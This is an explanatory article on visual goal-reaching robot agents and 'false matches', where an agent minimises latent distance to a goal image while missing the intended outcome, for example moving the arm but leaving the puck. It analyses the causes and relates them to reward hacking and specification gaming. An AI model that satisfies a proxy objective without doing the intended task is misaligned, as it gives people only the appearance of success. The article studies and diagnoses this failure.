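# Visual goal-reaching agents that match a goal image's embedding but miss the intended outcome

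## How an agent is trained or steered by a goal image

Visual goal-reaching is a branch of robot learning in which a person specifies a task with a goal image. The image shows the desired final scene, such as a table with a puck in the far left corner, and the robot has to act until its camera view matches it. Nobody writes down the puck's coordinates or a rule for when the task is done. The same setup works in simulation, where the robot can be as simple as a dot in a maze.

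Many systems compare the camera view with the goal image using an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, or latent. The agent tries to reduce the latent distance, which is the distance between the two images' embeddings. This distance can become small even when the puck the agent is supposed to move has not moved.

Some researchers use latent distance as a reward while they train a policy, a network that maps camera images to actions. Others train no policy and instead use a planner that searches, while the robot runs, for actions that reduce this distance.

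### Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to maximise the return. The return is the sum of future rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. An ordinary policy learns a single task, defined by one reward function. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal g as input alongside the current observation s, and its reward also depends on g. Training maximises the return averaged over many goals, so that one network can push the puck left for one goal and right for another.

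*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the basic reward as 1 when the state equals the goal and 0 otherwise. It also offers a reward that increases with the similarity between the embeddings of the state and the goal. The basic reward is nearly useless with images, because two photographs of the same table almost never match pixel for pixel and the agent would almost always receive 0.

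Many goal-conditioned methods learn a Q-function, Q(s, a, g), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s while pursuing goal g. Training moves Q(s, a, g) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g), where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. Each update needs one transition (s, a, s′), a goal and a reward r. This kind of learning is called off-policy because the transition can come from any policy, whatever goal that policy was pursuing.

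### Why do without object positions?

If a simulator reports the puck's position, the reward can simply be the negative distance from the puck to its target. A physical robot has no simulator to supply the coordinates, so someone has to engineer a reward by hand, and often a perception system too. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) set out to train an agent without simulator coordinates or a hand-engineered reward. They wanted it to practise by itself and later accept goals nobody had foreseen.

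Coordinates are also an awkward input when the number of objects varies, because the list of positions changes length. An image has the same number of pixels however many objects it shows. Nair and colleagues trained an agent with two pucks and tested it with zero, one or two, and it still performed well.

They did not want to compare raw pixels either, because similar physical arrangements can produce very different images. They used embeddings learned by a beta-VAE instead, hoping that distances between them would reflect the physical situation more closely.

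### The beta-VAE

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image s into a short code z, and the decoder tries to redraw the image from z. The encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance for each entry of the code, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training maximises

L = E[ log p(s | z) ] − β · KL( q(z | s) ‖ p(z) )

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image, summed over the pixels. The second penalizes use of the code through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q(z | s) departs from p(z). Here q(z | s) is the Gaussian that the encoder outputs for this image, and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

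For one entry with mean m and variance v, the divergence is ½(m² + v − 1 − ln v). An entry that ignores the image (m = 0, v = 1) has zero divergence and carries no information. An entry that records where the puck is needs a mean that changes with the puck's position and a small variance, both of which increase the divergence. Training therefore favors recording a feature only when it improves the redrawn image by more than the divergence penalty it adds.

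The weight β sets the strength of the KL penalty, and β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. Nair and colleagues used β = 5 and found values between about 1 and 10 effective. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats the penalty as a limit on the code's information capacity. It proposes raising that limit during training to avoid the loss of reconstruction accuracy in earlier β-VAEs.

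Neither term of the loss refers to a task. The encoder keeps details that improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty for encoding them, and these may not include the object the user cares about.

### Reinforcement learning with imagined goals

Nair and colleagues called their algorithm reinforcement learning with imagined goals, or RIG. It runs as follows.

1. Collect images. A random policy moves the arm about while the camera records. The simulated reaching task took 100 images, and the tasks with objects took 10,000.
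2. Train the beta-VAE on those images. From here on the embedding e(s) is the mean of the Gaussian that the encoder outputs.
3. Fit a new Gaussian to the embeddings of the collected images. Real embeddings do not spread out exactly like the reference distribution, so the fitted one is a better source of plausible goals.
4. Sample a latent goal z_g from the fitted Gaussian. No photograph lies behind it, hence "imagined".
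5. Act for an episode. The policy receives e(s) and z_g and outputs an action, with some noise for exploration. The system stores each transition in a memory, the replay buffer.
6. Draw stored transitions, swap the goals on many of them, compute the reward r = −‖e(s′) − z_g‖ for the state s′ that the action led to, and update the Q-function and the policy.
7. Train the VAE further from time to time on newly collected images, since an improving policy reaches places that the random one never did.

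At test time, the user supplies a real goal image g. The system encodes it once and gives e(g) to the policy in place of an imagined goal. The reward is then r = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖, the negative straight-line distance between the two embeddings. Its maximum is zero, reached when the embeddings coincide. Nair and colleagues also tried weighting the embedding's entries by the encoder's variances, but training worked better with the unweighted distance.

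The swapping in step 6 is called goal relabelling, and much of the agent's learning depends on it. If the policy aims for the left corner but knocks the puck to the right, the episode teaches it little about reaching the left corner, but it shows how to get the puck to the right. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) introduced the original form of the method, whose simplest variant replays each episode as if its final state had been the goal. Relabelling is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds.

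According to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), relabelling needs a way to compute the reward for the substitute goal. The hindsight form also assumes a yes-or-no reward and a function that maps each state to the goal it achieves. RIG meets the first condition with little compute because its reward is only a distance between two embeddings. Half of its replay goals come from states later in the same episode. The other half are sampled anew from the fitted Gaussian, so one push can serve as practice for goals the robot has never reached.

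That sample efficiency made training on a physical arm practical. Reaching took about 10,000 samples, or roughly an hour of robot time, and pushing a puck took about 25,000. But every relabelled reward comes from the same encoder, so more relabelling will not help if the encoder captures little information about the puck.

### Planning towards a goal image

Many newer systems learn a latent world model instead of a reward and a policy, and choose actions only when the robot is running. The model consists of an encoder and a predictor, which takes the current embedding and an action and outputs the next embedding. It is trained on recorded images and the actions that went with them, without rewards. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) describes pairing an encoder with a predictor as a common pattern, attractive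 because the user can change the goal image without anyone training a new reward predictor.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, an image encoder already trained on a very large image collection, and keeps it frozen while training only the predictor. It represents an image with a separate list of numbers for each of 196 patches, rather than one list summarizing the whole image.

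Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, described in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), combines a frozen encoder, pretrained on more than a million hours of internet video, with a predictor of about 300 million parameters trained on under 62 hours of robot video. It ran on real robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. For pick-and-place, it received three goal images in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place.

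LeWorldModel, the smallest of the three, has 15 million parameters. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels. Training on prediction error alone is not enough, because an encoder can reduce that error to zero by giving every image the same embedding. In a model with this failure, called collapse, every camera view would match every goal image at distance zero. A second loss term prevents collapse by pushing the embeddings to spread out like a Gaussian.

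All three plan in much the same way. The encoder embeds the current image and the goal image. For a candidate sequence of H actions, the predictor runs H times, each time on its own previous output, and arrives at a predicted final embedding ẑ_H. In DINO-WM and LeWorldModel the cost of the candidate is

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

while V-JEPA 2-AC adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones.

These planners search for a good action sequence using the cross-entropy method, which relies on repeated sampling. In LeWorldModel, the planner draws 300 random action sequences from a Gaussian, scores each one, and keeps the best 30. It then sets the Gaussian's mean and variance to those of the 30 and draws 300 more. The mean after the last round is the plan. On Push-T, a benchmark in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, Maes and colleagues ran 30 rounds, so the planner simulates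 9,000 sequences for each plan.

The method can settle on a suboptimal plan, and it struggles when the action space is large. Still, in tests by Zhou and colleagues on Push-T, with no correction along the way, it had a success rate of 86%, compared with 28% for following the gradient of the cost. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that latent distance alone determines the ranking, so a sequence that moves the block and a sequence that only moves the arm are ranked by the same measure.

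Predictions get worse the further ahead they run, because each error feeds into the next step. So the robot usually carries out only the first part of the plan, takes a new picture and plans again. This is called model predictive control. In DINO-WM, replanning raised success from 74% to 96% on a task with two rooms and a door, and from 86% to 90% on Push-T.

Planners also keep the imagined sequence, called the rollout, short. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) uses rollouts of five control steps in its main comparisons, on tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. Its score differs slightly from the formula above because it uses the smallest angle between the target embedding and any embedding in the rollout.

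Zhou and colleagues, Assran and colleagues, and Maes and colleagues report quite different settings. Their planning times come from different hardware and search sizes, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| System | Numbers per embedded image | Distance | Candidates per round × rounds | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 75,264 (196 patches × 384) | squared | 100 × 10 in the timing test | 53 seconds |
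| V-JEPA 2-AC | 360,448 (256 patches × 1,408) | absolute | 800 × 10 | 16 seconds |
| LeWorldModel | 192 | squared | 300 × 30 on Push-T, 300 × 10 elsewhere | under 1 second |

### Training on the distance versus minimising it at run time

RIG uses latent distance only during training. Once the robot is in use, the policy maps two embeddings to an action without computing a distance. A planner, by contrast, first uses the distance when the user supplies a goal image, because its encoder and predictor are trained without any goal.

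This affects how much work a repair takes. If the distance was a poor guide, a policy trained with it has learned the error and must be retrained, but a planner can use a new cost function with the same model. Mylonas and Spyropoulos left the encoder and world model unchanged and changed only how the planner scored predicted outcomes.

The two methods also differ in how far ahead they look. With RIG's discount factor of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for more than a third of its value, so a policy can in principle learn to take a detour that increases later reward. LeWorldModel's planner looks 25 environment steps ahead and scores each candidate plan by where it ends.

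A planner can also fail because its predictions are wrong. RIG computes its reward from real camera images, whereas a planner scores embeddings generated by its predictor. When a planned action goes wrong, the prediction may have been inaccurate, or it may have been accurate but the embedding distance gave a bad outcome a good score. To separate these causes, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned predictor with the real simulator, which makes no prediction errors, and scored outcomes by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. Planning still failed often when the target lay well beyond the rollout.

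## What counts as matching the embedding and missing the outcome

An attempt to reach a goal image can succeed in two ways. Latent success means the latent distance between the final camera image and the goal image falls below a chosen threshold. True success means the intended outcome was achieved, according to the simulator's state, an instrument or a person. An attempt can achieve both, either one alone, or neither.

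| | True success | No true success |
|---|---|---|
| **Latent success** | Real match: the puck is in place and the distance is small | **False match**: the distance is small but the puck has not moved |
| **No latent success** | Missed match: the puck is in place but the arm is not where the photo shows it | Ordinary failure: the puck is not in place and the distance is large |

A false match occurs when an agent matches the goal image's embedding but misses the intended outcome. The planner in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (Gao, Yang and Kingston, 2026) stops searching once a predicted embedding is within a set threshold of the goal's. The paper notes that meeting this threshold does not guarantee success in the real environment.

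The number of false matches depends on the threshold for matching the goal's embedding. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) examines three failures of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, where a dot has to pass through a doorway. The dot stopped 93, 109 and 83 pixels from the goal along the shortest path, but success required it to be within 16 pixels. Ranked by latent distance to the goal, those stopping points were among the closest 5%, 30% and 3% of all positions. A threshold at the closest 10% would count two of the three as false matches.

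Most planners have no threshold and only rank candidates, so for them the definition has to be relative. A case counts when a bad outcome has a smaller latent distance to the goal than a better one that was available. *PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a task in which a robot moves a cube. LeWorldModel's chosen plan left the cube 10 cm from its goal, while another candidate brought it within 1.49 cm. When Zeng and colleagues encoded images of both real results, the worse one had the lower cost, 207 against 345.

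### Other failures that lower the success rate

A success rate does not distinguish false matches from ordinary failures, which can have at least three other causes.

**The optimiser never reached a low latent distance.** To push a block, a robot may first have to move around it, which can increase the distance to the goal before reducing it. Gao and colleagues kept DINO-WM's world model and changed only the search, replacing the cross-entropy method with a branching tree of actions. On a real robot, the tree search solved 29 of 30 block-pushing problems, compared with 23 for the older method. On problems that needed a detour, it solved 9 of 10, compared with 5. The latent distance was good enough to solve these problems, but the older search failed to find the actions that would lower it.

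**The world model predicted wrongly.** In another of Zeng and colleagues' cube examples, the predicted costs were 2.87 for a plan that failed and 55.00 for one that worked. The costs of the real results were 227 and 81, so the encoder ranked the outcomes correctly, but the planner had only the predictions.

**The goal was out of reach.** The pictured state may be impossible to reach, or impossible to reach in the time allowed. A goal can also be reachable for the robot but too far away for the planner's short rollout. Alrasheed and colleagues ran tests with perfect predictions and a score based on true positions. When they moved the target from twenty control steps ahead to five, 165 previously failed attempts across sixteen tasks succeeded, and no previously successful attempt failed.

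### Three tests that separate the causes

The first test encodes the final camera image and checks its latent distance from the goal. The second replaces the predictor with the real simulator. The third also replaces the latent cost with an oracle cost computed from the true state. If a failure has a single cause, the results should look roughly like this.

| Cause | Final latent distance | With the simulator as predictor | With an oracle cost as well |
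|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading latent cost | Low, or lower than for better outcomes | Still fails | Succeeds |
| Wrong predictions | High, although the predicted distance was low | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Weak search | High | Still fails | May still fail |
| Goal out of reach | High | Still fails | Still fails |

The first test has to use the real final image, because in the example above, the predicted cost of 2.87 would have looked like a near-perfect match.

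For the second test, You and colleagues copied the simulator's state, ran each candidate in the copy and encoded the last frame. On Push-T, a copied state loses some of the physics, so they replayed the whole episode from its start for every candidate. *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning* (2026) describes the same workaround and reports a check on it. Replaying the recorded actions reproduced the goal image pixel for pixel, which also showed that the goal was reachable.

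On TwoRoom, with goals 75 steps away, replacing LeWorldModel's learned predictor with a perfect simulator while keeping the latent cost lowered the success rate from 24% to 19%. Quadrupling the number of candidates in the search raised success by at most 3.2 percentage points on any of four tasks. But when You and colleagues kept the simulator on TwoRoom and measured distance along a chain of neighbouring embeddings instead of in a straight line, success rose from 19% to 100%. The new cost was not an oracle, but the improvement shows that the original cost was the problem.

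Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, found a starker case in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. A planner using latent distance, with predictions from the simulator, failed all 72 attempts at six tasks with objects. The same planner closed a drawer every time and nearly always succeeded at a task that only required moving the arm, so it could search and control the arm well enough.

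The third test is harder to interpret, because an accurate cost can still guide search poorly. A cost that counts only the object's distance from its target stays the same until the robot touches the object, so a planner with a short rollout can't use it to choose between earlier actions. This may be why planning with a cost that Sakib and colleagues trained on true-state labels solved 67% of attempts at sliding a plate but none at the other five tasks. A cost that first rewarded approaching the object and then rewarded moving it averaged 68% across the six tasks. With the learned predictor back in place, planning with even that cost solved almost nothing. Both the cost and the predictor were at fault in these tasks, and fixing only one would have made that fault look harmless because the other would still have caused failures.

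One variant of the tests uses less computation because it skips the full planning run. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) took 300 candidate action sequences from each starting state and ran them all in the simulator. They then measured the rank correlation of physical error with both the predicted latent cost and the latent cost of the real result. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

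For LeWorldModel on Push-T, the correlation was 0.19 with predicted results and 0.63 with real ones, so the predictions caused much of the problem. On Reacher, a two-jointed arm, using real results instead of predicted ones raised it from 0.46 to 0.98. On the cube task, it stayed near zero even with real results for all five kinds of model tested, which suggests that the problem there is the cost. *CARE-WM* (2026) similarly proposes two correlations, one between predicted and real latent cost and another between real latent cost and physical outcome.

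These correlations are not a substitute for running the planner. Min and colleagues' candidates came from the last round of a search, so they had already passed the same filter and may be harder to rank than random plans. *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning* again replaced the predictor with the simulator on Push-T. For random candidates, one cost's ranking had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.68 with the block's distance from its goal, while two others stayed below 0.3. Yet planning with each of the three costs solved a similar number of goals, between 130 and 141.

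### When the photo shows the arm somewhere else

Suppose the goal photo shows a puck at its target and the robot arm in a far corner. The agent moves its arm to the corner but leaves the puck alone. *ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) reports that one policy did this in tests. Has the agent made a mistake?

Wang and colleagues argue that in manipulation tasks, people usually intend a goal to refer to movable objects, not to the arm or the fixed parts of the scene. The arm has to be somewhere when the person takes the photo, so its position may not be part of the goal. They therefore measure success by the object alone.

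One can argue that the agent should match both the puck and the arm, since the goal image shows both. Nothing in the pixels indicates that only the puck matters, and sometimes the arm does matter. The first of V-JEPA 2-AC's three pick-and-place images shows the object in the gripper, so the gripper is part of the intended outcome. Benchmarks also differ in what must match. In You and colleagues' evaluation, Push-T requires both the block and the pusher to be within 20 pixels of their positions in the goal image, while the cube task requires only that the cube be within 4 cm of its goal.

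I think the reply is right about the picture, but it does not excuse this agent.

If the goal is to match both the arm and the puck to the photo, an agent that moves only its arm to the corner has achieved half of it. It could have achieved the rest by pushing the puck into place first and then moving to the corner. This agent fails whether only the puck counts or everything in the photo counts, unless the user wanted nothing more than the arm's pose. An agent that delivers the puck and stops with its arm beside it succeeds if only the puck counts, but fails if everything in the photo does.

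The ambiguity is more serious when an agent cannot correct both the puck's position and the arm's. A photo does not show how many centimetres of puck error matter as much as one centimetre of arm error. The encoder's training sets that weighting without anyone choosing it. An added instruction can make the user's priorities explicit, and evaluators can avoid part of the problem by writing down the intended outcome before they run the agent.

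### Is this reward hacking?

In 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind gave a widely used definition of specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. A false match fits this definition if the objective is to reach a small latent distance, but fits less well if the objective is to reproduce the goal photo, because an agent that leaves the puck behind has not done so.

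*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) offers a more formal test, calling a substitute reward hackable if changing the policy can increase the expected return under that reward while lowering the true expected return. Zeng and colleagues' first cube example shows the same conflict on a small scale, since switching from the better plan to the worse one improves the latent score.

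Neither definition requires the agent to find inputs on which the encoder or predictor breaks down, although the word "hacking" suggests this. An encoder can represent both the arm and the puck correctly while the distance gives the arm too much weight. An agent that minimises this distance is simply pursuing a misweighted objective.

You et al. tested one version of the exploit explanation, that a planner might pick action sequences whose predicted embeddings are close to the goal but unlike any in the training data. They added a penalty for such embeddings while keeping straight-line distances between recorded ones. The penalty's effect ranged from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 14, and in most settings it was small or negative. In the setting with the 14-point gain, measuring distance along the chain of neighbours added another 53 points. Exploited predictions therefore explain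 at most a small part of those failures.

### False positive and false negative rewards

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, studied how a robot can learn from images when the true state is unavailable. With the yes-or-no rewards they considered, a false positive rewards the agent when it has not reached the goal, like a false match, and a false negative withholds the reward when it has, like a missed match.

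They argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives. A false positive encourages the agent to keep returning to the wrong state. After a false negative, the agent can still learn the task if some other view of the goal earns the reward, although it may learn more slowly or learn a less efficient policy.

To test this, they trained a simulated arm to reach a point and flipped some of its rewards at random. The arm still learned with a very large share of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased.

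One method rewards the robot only when the camera image exactly matches the goal image, which rules out false positives. It gets these matches through goal relabelling, using the image the robot has just reached as the goal in 45% of training samples. The exact-match reward can make the robot slower. If the nearest acceptable state is t steps away and any two acceptable states are at most d steps apart, the best policy under this reward takes at most (t + d)/t times as many steps as necessary. With t = 20 and d = 2, that is at most 10% more steps.

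On a simulated rope-pushing task, only this method and a reward based on the true state reached reasonable accuracy. Rewards from three learned embeddings, including a beta-VAE like RIG's, did worse. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the agent exploiting states where the learned reward is wrongly high. They did not report how often the agent did this, and they ran each experiment with only two random seeds.

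The flipping experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks. Equal error rates produce very different numbers of errors when few steps reach the goal. If 20 of 1,000 steps reach it, a 10% false positive rate adds 98 incorrect rewards, while a 10% false negative rate removes only 2 correct ones. The flips are also random, whereas an encoder's mistakes recur in the same places. If an encoder always gives one wrong state a high score, the agent may get the most reward by going there. The experiment may therefore understate the harm false matches can do.

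Later results are consistent with the argument but don't test it directly, because none of the studies varies the false-positive and false-negative rates separately. In every TwoRoom failure that You and colleagues examined, the agent got stuck in one area far from the goal, as Lin and colleagues' account of false positives would predict. Wang and colleagues' agents learned better from a reward based only on the object, but that change removes both kinds of error. The new reward neither favours matching the arm's pose nor penalises a delivered puck when the arm is elsewhere.

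The distinction is also less clear for planners that rank outcomes by distance. In Zeng and colleagues' cube example, you can say that the bad outcome scored too well or that the good one scored too badly. The planner makes the same choice either way, because only the order of the scores matters.

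## Why a large arm outweighs a small object in pixel and latent distance

The share of the image that a misplaced puck fills largely determines how much it adds to the distance from the goal image. This happens even with squared pixel error, which uses no neural network and is just the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels.

### Counting pixels

Suppose the current and goal images are greyscale, 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. The puck and the arm both differ from the table by 0.5, so each mismatched pixel adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the squared distance between the images. The puck covers 20 pixels. When it lies clear of its goal position, 40 pixels are wrong (20 where the puck is and 20 where it should be), which adds 10 to the distance. An arm movement that changes 200 pixels adds 50.

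As long as the arm and the puck don't cover each other, the costs add up.

| | Arm as in the goal image | Arm elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Puck at its goal | 0 | 50 |
| Puck elsewhere | 10 | 60 |

A perfect match still has the smallest distance to the goal image, but the metric ranks partial outcomes in the wrong order. An agent that copies the arm's pose and ignores the puck ends at a distance of 10, while an agent that delivers the puck and stops with its arm beside it ends at 50. If a planner's rollout is too short to do both, the plan with the smallest distance is to move the arm.

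Taking the square root, as RIG does with its latent distance, increases the arm's advantage further. From a starting distance of √60 ≈ 7.75, delivering the puck reduces the distance by 0.67, while aligning the arm reduces it by 4.58, nearly seven times as much.

The agent also gets almost no direction from the puck's 10 units. If k of the puck's 20 pixels overlap the goal position, the cost is 0.25 × 2 × (20 − k) = 10 − 0.5k. With no overlap the cost stays at 10, so pushing the puck from 60 pixels away to 10 doesn't lower it. A round puck of this size is about 5 pixels across, so the cost changes only over the last 5 pixels of its path. A long, thick arm overlaps its goal pose over much more of its movement, so its cost can fall gradually.

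Roboticists met this problem well before latent planners. *Visual Servoing from Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes it for cameras that move until their view matches a target image, where comparing whole images works only from a small range of starting poses. *Hierarchical Foresight* (2019) calls pixel distance a "simple yet sparse" metric and adds intermediate goal images. In *Visual Foresight* (2018), the user marks a pixel on the object and a destination for it. The cost is that pixel's expected distance from the destination, so it has no flat region and keeps falling as the object gets closer.

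*Know Thyself* (2021) tested pixel cost on a simulated robot pushing blocks, using the simulator for predictions. The goal image showed one object moved by 10 cm and no robot. Planning with pixel cost brought the object within 1 cm of its goal in 16% of attempts, compared with 95% when the cost excluded the robot's pixels. The pixel-cost planner tended to move the robot out of the picture instead of moving the object. A goal image without the robot is an extreme case, since the arm then adds to the cost wherever it is visible. But Sakib and colleagues later found a large imbalance even with the arm in both images. On nine Meta-World tasks, shifting the hand by 5 cm increased the raw pixel distance 6 to 35 times as much as leaving the object just off target.

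### What a beta-VAE keeps

RIG measures distance in the embedding of a beta-VAE instead of in pixels, but the number of pixels an object covers still affects that embedding, because the VAE's training loss sums reconstruction error over the whole image. Wang and colleagues attribute the distorted reward in such agents to the VAE encoding everything in view, including the arm.

The effect can be calculated exactly when the encoder and decoder are linear, meaning that they only multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add. The variation among the training images then splits into directions, each a fixed pattern of pixel changes. A direction's variance λ measures how strongly the images vary along it. At equal contrast, a pattern that touches 200 pixels has five times the variance of one that touches 40. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective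 on Posterior Collapse* that the best linear VAE recovers the principal components, which are the directions with the largest variance.

Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, worked out which directions in the data a linear VAE keeps despite the penalty on using the code. It keeps a direction only if λ, the data's variance along that direction, is greater than βσ², where β is the weight on the penalty and σ² is the decoder's noise variance. A larger σ² makes reconstruction errors count less in the loss.

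A single direction is enough to see why. The encoder outputs a Gaussian whose mean varies across images with variance M and whose own noise variance is v. The best linear decoder leaves an average squared error of λv/(M + v), so the average loss, up to a constant, is

(λ / 2σ²) · v/(M + v) + (β/2) · (M + v − 1 − ln v)

The reconstruction term depends only on the noise share v/(M + v). For any fixed share, the penalty is smallest when M + v = 1. Putting that in leaves λv/2σ² − (β/2) ln v, which is smallest at v = βσ²/λ. The variance of the latent mean is therefore

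M = 1 − βσ²/λ

If λ is at or below βσ², the formula gives v ≥ 1. The best available choice is then v = 1 and M = 0, so the code for that direction is pure noise.

RIG uses the mean as its embedding, so M determines how much a direction adds to latent distance. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) call this contribution metric leverage. On average, a direction adds twice its variance to the squared distance between two independently drawn images.

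| λ as a multiple of βσ² | Latent-mean variance M | Average squared distance, 2M | The same divided by the encoder's noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 198 |

Suppose the puck's direction is at 1.1 times the threshold and the arm's is at 10 times. Their latent-mean variances are 0.09 and 0.9, so the arm contributes ten times as much to squared latent distance. If the puck's direction falls below the threshold, moving the puck doesn't change the latent distance, and an agent trained on this distance gets no reward for moving it.

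The table also shows that a VAE helps when the object's variance is well above the threshold. With the puck at twice the threshold and the arm at ten times, the fivefold gap in pixel variance shrinks to less than twofold in the embedding. For an object near or below the threshold, the embedding is worse than pixels. Raising β from 1 to 5 multiplies the threshold by five.

The last column may help explain why Nair and colleagues had better results with the unweighted distance, although they did not test this explanation. In the linear case, weighting by the encoder's variances widens the gap between arm and puck from tenfold to ninetyfold.

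A small latent also discards information. A linear VAE with four latent dimensions keeps at most the four directions with the largest variance. *VJEPA* (2026) bases a comparison on this expectation, using a linear VAE of that size and images that contain high-variance distractors.

### What the linear result leaves out

The invented image has room for about 350 puck positions that don't overlap, and each is a separate pattern of pixels. The puck's total variance, about 5 units, is therefore spread over many directions in pixel space, at roughly 0.014 each. A linear VAE could drop the puck for this reason alone.

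A nonlinear encoder can store the puck's position in two numbers from which the decoder draws the puck, so encoding the position can remove all 5 units of squared error together. The benefit still depends on pixel count. Picking out one of 350 positions takes at least ln 350 ≈ 5.9 nats of KL divergence, which the loss multiplies by β, and lowers the reconstruction term by at most 5/(2σ²). The same amount of information about a 100-pixel arm lowers it by up to 25/(2σ²).

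RIG's decoder also differs from the one in the theorem. It outputs a probability for each pixel and has no σ², so βσ² is only an approximate guide for RIG.

Training may not reach the best solution either. Lucas and colleagues trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on handwritten digits and measured the share of dimensions that carried almost no information. This share fell from 90% to 27% to 3% as they lowered σ² from 10 to 1 to 0.1, much as the linear theory suggests. On photographs of faces, the shares at the same settings were 81%, 3% and 33%, which a simple threshold does not predict. When they let the network learn σ² on the digits, the result depended on the starting value. Two runs ended with similar σ², 1.32 and 1.19, but the shares were 74% and 23%.

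*The Usual Suspects?* (2019) proved that, for a broad class of nonlinear VAEs, enough decoder noise makes an uninformative code better than a given informative one. Wang and Ziyin found that their thresholds roughly predicted when small nonlinear networks lost each feature of handwritten digits. Their theory covers only the best solution. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) extended the analysis to training and found a value of β above which only the empty code is stable. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) disputes Wang and Ziyin's claim that learning the encoder's noise variance does not contribute to the loss of features.

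Older papers also describe VAEs that failed to reproduce small or thin features. *Generative and Discriminative Voxel Modeling with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) reports that a VAE for three-dimensional shapes struggled with the thin parts of tables and chairs, and suggests that denser parts dominated the loss. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021), a VAE trained on Atari games reproduced the background but omitted the foreground completely. Neither paper varied object size while holding everything else fixed, so these results illustrate the argument but don't test it.

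### Averages over patches

DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC do not train their encoders to redraw pixels. They compare images patch by patch. Averaged over the patches, DINO-WM's squared distance is

D = (1/N) · Σ ‖f_p − g_p‖²

where f_p and g_p are the features of patch p in the predicted image and the goal image, and N is the number of patches.

Suppose the puck fits inside one patch and the arm fills ten. Moving the puck clear of its goal position changes two patches, and moving the arm clear of its own changes twenty. If each changed patch adds the same amount c to the total distance, then averaging over 196 patches gives about 0.01c for the puck and 0.1c for the arm. Averaging divides both distances by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of plans.

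This argument's weak point is its assumption that every changed patch adds the same amount. A pretrained encoder could respond more strongly to a puck than to a stretch of robot arm. Because the cost squares feature differences, each puck patch would need a difference about 3.2 times as large as an arm patch's to cancel a tenfold difference in patch count. These encoders also mix information between patches, so a moving arm can change features in patches it doesn't cover. Measurements so far suggest that the encoder's response to the object isn't strong enough to offset the arm's larger patch count. *DOCK* (2026), for example, attributes only 2.8% of one such cost to the object's patches.

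*Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning* reports that on Push-T, with the simulator providing perfect predictions, the most frequent failure under a patch-feature cost was that the pusher ended at its goal but the T-shaped block was out of place.

A separate problem is that a coarse grid can blur a small object's location. *StarWM* (2026) reports that its 8-by-8 grid could not locate objects cleanly once they became too small. But an object can be easy to locate from the features and still hardly affect the distance. Sakib and colleagues trained a linear readout on the frozen DINOv2 features used in one planner's cost function, and it located the object to within the task's tolerance.

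Hu and colleagues construct a case in which a linear readout recovers the state exactly, yet the correlation between latent and state distances is arbitrarily close to zero. This is possible because a readout can scale up a coordinate that varies only slightly, while a plain distance uses every coordinate at its existing scale.

### Encoders trained only to predict

LeWorldModel's loss does not require reconstructing the image either, and its anti-collapse term pushes all 192 entries of the embedding towards equal variance. But even if the variances were exactly equal, a cube whose position took up three directions would supply only 3/192, or 1.6%, of the average squared distance, and the other 189 directions would supply the rest.

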